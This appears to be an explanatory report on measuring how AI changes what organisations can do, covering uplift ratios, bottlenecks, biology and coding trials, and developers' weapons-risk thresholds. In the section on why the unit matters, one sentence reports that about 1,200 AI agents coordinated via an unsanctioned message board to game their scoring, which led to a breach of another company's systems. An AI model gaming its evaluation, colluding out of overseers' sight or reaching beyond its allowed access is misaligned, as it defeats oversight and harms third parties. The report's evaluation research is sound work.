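# Measuring how AI changes what organisations can do

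## What it means for AI to change what an organisation can do

An organisation is a set of people, and now often AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), who divide work towards a shared result. Teams, firms, laboratories, state weapons programmes and criminal groups are all organisations. In most research on what AI adds to human ability, researchers give a model to one person and score one task, so they do not measure organisations. Measuring how AI changes what an organisation can do means finding out how much more or less the whole group can achieve with AI. Managers want to know this because they pay for the tools, and AI developers and governments want to know because some of the harms they fear most, such as making a biological weapon, would often require a group.

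Suppose a group's project takes ten weeks, with four spent drafting and six spent testing the draft and waiting for approval. If an AI system doubles the speed of drafting, drafting takes two weeks and the whole project takes eight. A test of the drafters would show a doubling in speed, but the group works only 25% faster (10/8 = 1.25). Even if drafting took no time, the project would still take six weeks. Testing and approval are the project's bottleneck, a stage of work that limits the speed of the whole however fast the other stages become.

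Real teams have had a similar problem. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave twelve researchers in three teams 100 minutes and a choice of AI tools to produce an empirical paper. All three teams complained that they could not absorb what the AI produced. Observers logged 33 uses of AI but could record what the team decided about the output in only six. The sprint illustrates a bottleneck in checking, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the bottleneck, because there were no comparison teams without AI and the tight deadline may explain much of the trouble.

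### Ways in which AI changes a group's results

In the ten-week project, the same people produce more in a given time. AI can also let fewer or less skilled people do work that used to need more people or more skill. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, is the usual example. Staff worked on real business problems alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI, and individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it.

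A third possibility is that a result once out of reach becomes possible. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's guide for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to climbing a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is the actor's expertise, money, materials, access and staff, and AI adds rungs to it. A state or a criminal organisation already has many of these resources, so the same help from AI may make the outcome feasible for it while leaving a novice far short.

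These changes call for different precautions, and a single figure can combine them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines volume uplift as the number of attack attempts per attacker times the number of attackers with AI, divided by the same product without it. If AI doubled the attempts per attacker and raised the number of attackers by half, volume uplift would be three. That figure alone wouldn't show how much of the increase came from existing attackers working faster and how much from new ones. The paper treats a move to larger, better-defended targets separately and has no simple equation for it.

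AI can also make a group perform worse. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, put automated players into teams playing a cooperative video game. The software was better at the game than nearly all the human players, but overall team performance fell. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people bumped into one another more and coordinated less; the loss was large in teams of low and medium skill, while highly skilled teams did not perform worse. The experiment shows that adding a stronger member does not always make a stronger team, though a one-minute video game is very different from work in a laboratory or a firm.

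More output need not mean a better result either. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams a product-design task and varied when each team could use the same language model. Teams that had it for 15 minutes while collecting ideas earned higher creativity ratings from experts than teams without AI. Teams that had it for 15 minutes only afterwards, while choosing among their ideas and developing the best, submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in rated creativity. If the raters had added as little as 0.1 points per proposal, these late users would have scored higher than the teams without AI, so whether AI helped them depended on whether the evaluator counted the number of proposals.

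### The basic terms

Management scholars define organisational capability as the ability to perform a planned set of tasks, using resources, to achieve a specific outcome (TheoryHub, following Helfat and Peteraf, 2003). A convenient measure of this ability is the probability that the organisation achieves a stated result within a stated time and budget.

That probability depends on more than what the members know. *Relic* (2026), a paper on lasting organisations of AI agents, distinguishes capability that an organisation retains in its shared structure, whatever happens to the members who built it, from the abilities of a model, of an agent with tools and memory, and of a temporary team. A firm has this retained capability if, for example, its test procedures still work after the engineer who wrote them has left.

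A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems on which researchers score a model's output, usually by machine and without human participants. Benchmarks are suited to measuring technical difficulty. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with organisational difficulty, using the example of an employee who must work out staff service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are scattered across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and a benefits administrator. Some of the facts conflict, some are confidential, and there is a deadline. Most benchmarks remove this kind of difficulty by giving the model the goal, the information and the authority to act from the start. Barres and colleagues used a language model to classify 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 (23%) claimed to include any organisational condition,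 such as divided authority or dependence on other people's work. Among benchmarks published in 2026, the share was a third.

An *uplift study* compares people with access to an AI system to people without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small example in which researchers asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

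The words "group" and "uplift" cause confusion in descriptions of such studies. "The group with access" is usually a set of individuals who share a condition but work alone, not a team. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes that AI helps. "Uplift" is still in common use, so it is best to read it as a change in either direction.

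The *baseline* is what the same actor could do without the AI system under test. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) specify a baseline of individuals or teams with search engines, documentation and the other tools they would ordinarily have. An earlier measurement of the same people is not a substitute for a comparison group, since people improve with practice and other things change in the meantime.

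The *unit of analysis* is the thing whose outcome researchers count. It was a person at Los Alamos and is the group in the ten-week project. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards are necessary.

### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple measure of uplift:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

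A value of 1 means no change, 5 means a fivefold improvement, and anything below 1 means that AI made matters worse. Because the units cancel, one can set a ratio for accuracy beside a ratio for speed. The convenience has a price, which the ten-week project makes plain. If every stage takes exactly its stated time, the same group with the same AI system gives all of these results:

| What the evaluator counts | Without AI | With AI | U |
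|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts per week of drafting | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Projects finished per week | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Probability of finishing within twelve weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of finishing within nine weeks | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Probability of finishing within seven weeks | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The nine-week row has an infinite ratio because the baseline is zero. Any performance above zero with AI would give the same result, and the ratio grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that an actor can now do a task they could not do at all before, and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. This reading is sensible when the baseline really is zero.

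In a small trial, the unaided success rate may appear to be zero when it isn't. If each unaided participant had a one-in-five chance of success, a comparison group of five would still produce no successes about a third of the time. At Los Alamos, three people with AI and one without finished on the first attempt, so U, the ratio of aided to unaided successes, was 3. If that one person had failed, U would have been infinite. This problem is hard to avoid because Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that almost nobody can finish unaided, to leave room for AI to improve the success rate, and the ratio is least stable on such tasks.

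Ratios also shrink when the baseline is high. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that states may gain less than others in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because states already have specialists, data and equipment. In an invented example, AI raises a lone amateur's chance of completing a dangerous project from 0.1% to 1%, and a state laboratory's from 40% to 60%. The amateur's chance is multiplied by 10 and the laboratory's by only 1.5, but the laboratory gains 20 percentage points and the amateur 0.9.

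The choice between ratio and difference can therefore determine whose gains exceed a safety threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, instead uses the difference, which must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. In the invented case, a cut-off of five would flag only the amateur, while a cut-off of 10% of the scale would flag only the laboratory. Neither accounts for the number of amateurs. Anyone who reports U should at least report the two figures used to calculate it.

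Uplift does not measure whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. U can still be well above 1 in such cases. If a person scores 40 alone, the AI 80 alone and the two together 60, working with the AI has raised the person's score by half, but leaving the task to the AI would have produced a higher score. The AI's score alone matters to an organisation that can hand over whole stages of its work, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing it as a separate condition.

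### Why the unit matters for safety

A developer may define a threshold by what a group could do, then use trials on individuals to judge whether a model meets it. These trials can overstate or understate how much the model changes what the group can do. In the ten-week project, they would overstate it, because drafting becomes twice as fast but most of the time saved is lost at the bottleneck.

Studies of individuals can also understate how much AI changes what an organisation can do. Suppose a harmful project needs five specialist skills and an AI system can supply only one of them. People tested individually would fail with or without the system, since each would still lack several skills, and the study would find no uplift. But a group that already had the other four specialists would go from certain failure to a real chance of success. Chan and colleagues similarly write that organised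 groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into operational capacity, while lone actors remain short of expertise and practical skill. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), larger organisations can also specialise, keep going after failures and run several lines of work at once, which no single person can do, however skilled.

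Romero-Severson and colleagues kept participants apart because they had lone attackers in mind, and they say a concern with groups or institutions would call for a study in a group setting. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. An organisation may even consist largely of software, and testing one agent by itself would miss how agents coordinate. In July 2026, as Barres and colleagues recount, around 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, which led to a breach of the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

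### The order of the work

An evaluator first states the claim, specifying which organisation and AI system it concerns, what result is expected, by when, at what cost and compared with what. For the invented project, the claim might be that the group will finish within nine weeks using this system. The evaluator next models the claim by listing the stages and working out how much a gain in one stage can improve the final result. Here the model gives eight weeks, so the claim fails if testing and approval take more than a week longer than usual, as they might if faster drafting produces worse drafts. The evaluator then chooses a measure, which here should be the time from start to approval, not the number of drafts. The evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigns AI to some groups or, where a trial is impossible, from the organisation's own records. Finally, the evaluator compares the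 evidence with the threshold. This comparison is sound only if both concern the same kind of organisation, result and time span.

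## What tests of single users show and what they leave out

In single-user tests, one person or one model does a self-contained task. The main ones are in biology, because of the fear of biological weapons, and in software, because programmers took up AI tools early.

### Trials in biology

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial than the one at Los Alamos. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters off. This group also got GPT-5 and Claude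 Opus 4.1 when they came out partway through the trial.

Access to large language models (LLMs) made no detectable difference to the main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people with LLM access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

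The researchers' other measures suggest a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, though anything from 0.74 to 2.62 was plausible.

Experts had expected more. Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters were wrong about both the baseline and the uplift. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, took part in the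 trial. It counts a firmer baseline among the trial's main benefits, because people had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided.

A second trial from the same period had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Working with the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, they gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with a science or engineering background did each coding task in one condition only. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through,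 Claude Opus 4.

The two trials used many of the same models, so better AI is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. Zhang and colleagues scored written answers and code, while Active Site's participants had to keep cells alive. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trials also differed in how they treated partial progress, since each correct answer raised Zhang and colleagues' accuracy score, while Active Site's completion rate counted only participants who finished the whole laboratory sequence.

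Zhang and colleagues also compared their novices with experts on the four problem sets that allowed it, and novices with AI outperformed the experts on three. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or consult colleagues. A working virologist would normally at least consult colleagues.

AI also helps experts. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, describes one trial. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. On average, the Mythos Preview group scored 64% of the available points and the internet-only group scored 37%.

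That is an uplift ratio of about 1.7 in points. But graders also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure, and the average protocol written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of them. Nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol. The share of people who produced something that would work was therefore zero both with and without AI, which leaves the uplift ratio on that measure undefined. A company deciding on safeguards has reason to look at both measures, since points can rise for several generations of models before anyone writes a complete protocol.

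Anthropic ran a smaller trial of the same kind in chemistry for its next major model, Claude Mythos 5. According to the June 2026 system card, seven chemists with doctorates worked independently with the model and three worked with only the internet. The model's help was significant, but three people are too few to establish a reliable baseline.

### Trials of software developers

The best-known trial in software is now mostly of historical interest. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, 246 in all, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers nevertheless believed that AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by 40 percentage points on average, according to a later survey report by METR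 (2026).

In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were likely the tasks where it would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several agents at once and did other work in the meantime, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

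A trial needs people who will work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. One of METR's workarounds was to have an AI judge estimate how long tasks in 5,305 coding transcripts would have taken without AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by a factor of between 1.5 and 13 for seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. That range covers only work for which the staff chose to use a coding agent.

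Another approach is to give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't hold back awkward tasks. However, the speed-up is relative to using the older model, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

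The pilot still measured one person at a time. METR has begun to assess a whole company in a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What these designs hold fixed

The trials cover different subjects but leave out many of the same parts of working in an organisation. Active Site told its participants what to produce and how it would judge success, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a list of the materials in stock. They still had to work out which materials they needed, but they did not have to buy anything, find premises or persuade anyone to approve an order. They also had no colleagues, so nobody recruited anyone, divided up the work or checked another person's samples. Active Site blocked email and messaging, let people read online forums but not post in them, and offered no technical instruction.

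Active Site had good reasons to keep participants apart. It wanted to know what a novice could do without outside help. If participants could have messaged a friend with a biology degree, a better result in the AI group might have been due to the friend rather than the AI. Keeping them apart also means that each of the 153 participants counts as a separate observation. Some researchers have tested teams instead. The think tank RAND, for example, had teams plan simulated attacks in an earlier red-team study.

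Benchmarks leave out even more. Barres and colleagues found that only 23% of the prominent benchmarks they audited were described as including any organisational condition. Their example of the service dates after a merger is technically easy but organisationally hard, and a typical benchmark would include only the easy part, subtracting one date from another. Conversely, an engineering problem with a complete specification may be extremely hard but require no contact with anyone.

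The number of people is a poor guide to organisational difficulty. A hundred people working on unrelated problems need little coordination, but two people can get stuck if each is waiting for the other to decide. Including several agents in a benchmark is therefore not enough to make it a test of organisational ability.

Even the 23% is generous, because it counts benchmarks that are described as including an organisational condition but don't report a separate score for it. Benchmarks tend to include these conditions in the forms that are easiest to write down. Authority is usually a written policy that the model must follow, and scattered information is usually a set of documents that it must reconcile. Almost no benchmarks include work with colleagues, partly because a colleague's reactions are hard to reproduce from one test to the next. Designers often use a language model to play the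 colleague, but nobody yet knows how well it stands in for a person.

Barres and colleagues do not think benchmarks should always include these conditions, and note that keeping the setting constant can be essential for measuring technical ability. Suppose a model gets the service date wrong in a full simulation of the merged firm. It may have miscounted the years, trusted the wrong document or never asked the consultant. A plain test of date arithmetic would rule the first explanation in or out within minutes. Its score is misleading when someone reads it as a measure of how well the model would do the employee's job.

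### When the gain to the organisation is smaller

A single-user trial usually stops timing when the person finishes, but in an organisation the work then goes to someone else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. A trial that timed only the programmers would have recorded their productivity gain but not the time their colleagues spent on review.

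People may also use the time they save for less important work. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests this may be because a researcher can use AI to build, for example, an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long and that the project hardly needs. These are people's own estimates, and METR's earlier trial is a reason to distrust their size. Even so, an organisation that plans around the increase in speed may overestimate the increase in value.

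Averages can also mislead because an organisation often needs one good result rather than a high average. In Anthropic's virology trial, protocols had an average of 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, but the best protocol in each group had two critical failures. An organisation that commissioned ten or twelve drafts and kept only the best would have gained nothing on this measure from the newer model, provided it could tell which draft was best. The groups were small, and the best drafts might well differ in a larger trial.

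In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up the laboratory, tested the steps separately and simplified some of them. They warn against concluding that participants could have run a complete project. If AI is less useful for the missing stages than for those tested, a trial of the whole project would show a smaller effect.

The single-user figure is still a valid measure of one stage. If that stage is the slowest in the organisation, most of the gain will show up in the organisation's overall output. An evaluator also needs such a figure for each stage before applying the bottleneck formulas later in this report, and a controlled trial is a much better source than a manager's guess.

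### When the gain to the organisation is larger

Single-user tests can also miss gains that appear only when people combine their work. Suppose a project has three stages, each in a different speciality, and all three must succeed. AI raises a specialist's chance of success from 60% to 80% at their own stage, and from 10% to 15% at either of the others.

| Who does the project | Chance of success without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points |
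|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist doing all three stages | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Three specialists, each doing their own stage | 21.6% | 51.2% | 29.6 |

A trial with 77 lone specialists in each group, as many as had AI at Active Site, would expect fewer than one success without AI and fewer than two with it. The researchers would almost certainly report no detectable effect. Yet the same AI system would take the three-person team from about one chance in five to one in two. (The lone specialist's *ratio* is actually the larger of the two, at 3 against 2.4, but no trial of that size could measure it.)

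Colleagues can also rescue work that would otherwise fail. Suppose a plan written without AI contains six fatal errors and one written with AI contains four. A lone planner who never notices them fails either way, so a single-user test that counts only working plans would show no uplift. If three reviewers check each plan, and each has an even chance of spotting any particular error, all three will miss a given error one time in eight. They would then have a 45% chance of catching every error in the first plan and a 59% chance in the second, so AI would raise the group's chance of success by 14 percentage points.

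This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss different things, but reviewers who all consult the same model might miss the same ones. Their expertise matters too. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026, it observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. A group with one such person positioned to catch errors may get more from the model than its members' average performance would suggest.

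Organisations can also run many attempts in parallel. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If AI raises each attempt's chance to 10%, the group's chance rises to 65%, a gain of 25 percentage points compared with five for each attempt. Parallel attempts magnify the gain in this way only when the group might well fail without AI. At Active Site, five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the core tasks. An organisation that assigned those 76 people and needed only one success would therefore have succeeded without AI, which could have added only speed or more successes.

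Finally, a group can leave the AI to whoever is best at using it. In a single-user trial, all participants have to use it themselves, and many do so poorly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. As METR says of the Active Site trial, this kind of test measures the model's ability and the participants' skill with it together. The result is appropriate for estimating what ordinary people would achieve, but too low for a group that includes a skilled user.

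Anthropic has begun to test such combinations. For Mythos 5, it paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. Graders thought the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, partly because they noticed a drawback that the model had not flagged. However, graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the non-specialists'.

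These exercises are closer to real group work than the trials of lone biologists, and they suggest that a general biologist with a good operator can make up for much of the missing specialist knowledge. They are weaker as measurements of uplift because every pair had the model, so the 40 to 95 days are the graders' estimate rather than an observed baseline. They also included no biologists working alone with the model, so they don't show how much the operator added.

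### Cost, and the fit with safety thresholds

Trials of individuals are much easier to run than trials of groups. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. If each participant had been a team of five, the same number of observations would have required 765 people. METR also expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and research that could help an attacker needs closer supervision.

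Thorough trials can also be too slow to inform release decisions. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR proposes running thorough trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests, which companies can repeat for every model. A thorough trial may cost no more than building a benchmark. METR estimates that LAB-Bench, a widely used biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million to build, but running an existing benchmark on another model costs little.

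Whether a single-user test is good enough depends on the threshold. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make a known kind of weapon. For individuals, a trial of lone novices is close to the right test, and adding colleagues would make it worse. The Active Site trial fits this case well, except that its participants did not have to obtain the equipment. It fits groups less well, since novices who work together can divide the tasks and check one another's results.

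The higher threshold is met if the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. A test of individuals can show whether the model's advice is as good as the specialist's, but not whether the rest of the team would recognise good advice, act on it and catch the model's mistakes.

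## Stating which organisation, which task and which threshold

The first step in an evaluation is to write down a claim that evidence could prove wrong. "This model significantly helps groups to cause harm" does not qualify, because almost any result fits some reading of "groups" and "significantly". A claim in this form does:

*An organisation of type O with resources R, given system A for time T, achieves result Y with probability p, against q without A.*

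### A harmless example

Suppose a county archive wants to put 10,000 old photographs online. Its managers expect an AI system to help, mainly by reading the handwriting on the backs of the prints and drafting captions. Their claim might be:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| O, the type of organisation | A county archive with four staff, one of whom handles copyright |
| R, its resources | £60,000, one scanner and an online catalogue |
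| A, the AI system | A named version of a model that can read images, with half a day of training for each member of staff |
| T, the time | Six months |
| Y, the result | All 10,000 photographs online, with copyright checked and errors in no more than 5% of a sample of captions |
| p, the probability with AI | 70% |
| q, the probability without AI | 20%, with the same staff, money and time and the usual software |

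Changing any slot can change the answer. Without the copyright specialist, the archive might finish its captions in a month and still be unable to publish. If Y were the number of captions written, the claim would cover only the stage that AI speeds up most. The entry for A has to include the model, tools and training. In a safety evaluation, it also has to specify whether the safety filters are on, because what a model can do without filters is a separate claim from what an ordinary user can get from it.

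The probabilities describe a class of archives, so one archive that finished on time would show very little. If researchers gave the system to 20 similar archives and 14 finished on time, while 4 of 20 comparison archives did, the results would match the claim. The comparison archives also need the same budget, or the trial will partly measure the effect of extra money. If the AI system costs £5,000, each comparison archive should have £5,000 to spend on something else, such as a temporary cataloguer.

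A claim can also fail because q is wrong. If 12 of the 20 comparison archives finished, the system would have added only 10 percentage points, even though the managers were right about p. Evaluators can learn more by recording why the probability changed. CSIS recommends noting which bottleneck the model eases, which human tasks and physical constraints remain, and whether the same ability also helps defenders.

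### Who the current thresholds are about

Safety thresholds specify only some of these details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has the fullest description of an organisation. Its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns a "well-resourced team" developing a novel weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The policy's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The model would have to replace a specialist who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, and the team's work must run from design to deployment. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold therefore specifies O, R, Y and the baseline, but not a time limit or a probability of success.

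OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole production process without human intervention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats these definitions as Tiers 2 and 3.

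The two documents differ on cyberattacks. The High level covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", whoever the attacker is. Tier 2 has almost the same wording but adds that the model must give substantial uplift to "small organizations". An attack tool that only a large intelligence service could operate might therefore meet the High definition but not the Tier 2 one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, so the wording may soon change again.

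Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to its existing critical ones in version 3.1, released in April. In the September 2025 version, the critical level for biological, chemical and similar weapons concerned actors with low to medium resources, which could describe a small group or a lone novice with some money. The critical level for cyberattacks did not specify an actor.

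| Actor | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | Anthropic, known weapons; OpenAI, High and Tier 2 | None |
| Small groups | Anthropic, known weapons; Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | OpenAI, Tier 2 |
| Experts and expert teams | Anthropic, novel weapons (a team); OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 (one expert) | None |
| State programmes | None by name | None by name |
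| A model working without people | OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 | OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 |
| Not specified | None | OpenAI, High; Google DeepMind, September 2025 version |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and it no longer has one for state weapons programs. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold in May, and the phrase now appears only in the policy's record of changes. Anthropic said it made the May revision to track the threat of concern more closely.

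A modest state programme would usually still fit the description of a well-resourced team, but the kind of help that counts has changed. The 2025 threshold depended on how much the model would help the programme, whereas the current one depends on whether the model could replace a scarce specialist. A state that already employs such a specialist, and would just work much faster with AI, fits the old wording better than the new.

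### Gaps between the thresholds and the evidence

The novel-weapons threshold is about a team, but much of the published evidence is about individuals. Anthropic's virology trial used lone biologists, and its later exercises used pairs. Neither resembles a programme with millions of dollars, and a written plan is only part of the work from design to deployment. The trials therefore differ from the threshold in O, R and Y. They can still be useful if the evaluator explains why a result for a lone biologist should hold for a team, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

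The mismatch is greater for OpenAI's Tier 2 on cyberattacks. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests that serve as proxies for the risk. It also considers evidence from expert red-teamers (people who try to make the model cause harm), consultants and outside evaluators, and then makes a "holistic judgment". This process does not require anyone to observe a small organisation using the model. OpenAI partly compensates by treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

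That happened with the model Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The evidence fits the claim better here, because the Critical level concerns what a model can do without a person guiding each step, so it is appropriate to test the model alone. The conclusion still assumes that Astra has the right tools and access, which are resources that somebody has to supply.

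Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI puts a number on uplift in these thresholds. The model must "significantly help" in one case and give "meaningful" or "substantial" help in others. OpenAI does put numbers on the harm, though its two documents disagree. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. (Thresholds on the speed of AI research do include numbers, as a later section explains.)

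Anthropic argues for leaving the numbers out because AI is developing too quickly for anyone to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It says developers should instead have to make a strong argument for safety, but admits that they may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's policy, makes a related criticism, that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Flexibility is reasonable while the science is immature, but it means that two evaluators can agree that AI raises a group's chance of success from 10% to 15% and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. The cut-off in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a gain of at least 10% of the scale,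 would settle that case, but the answer could be wrong.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the gain. OpenAI compares a novice's performance with what the tools of 2021 would allow, and Anthropic uses the AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed date prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Suppose a group's chance of success is 20% without AI and each of five successive models adds four percentage points. None of the five would reach a 10-point threshold when compared with the model before it, but together they double the group's chance to 40%. A fixed date is harder to use in experiments, because researchers can deny AI to a comparison group but cannot easily give it the internet of 2021.

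### Why the actor changes the answer

In the photograph example, a lone volunteer with a laptop but no scanner and no authority to publish would have no chance of success, even if AI could read every line of handwriting. The same system raises the county archive's chance of success by 50 percentage points. A national library with its own transcribers might go from 95% to 99%. If it handles 200 such collections a year, that four-point gain would mean finishing eight more of them on time.

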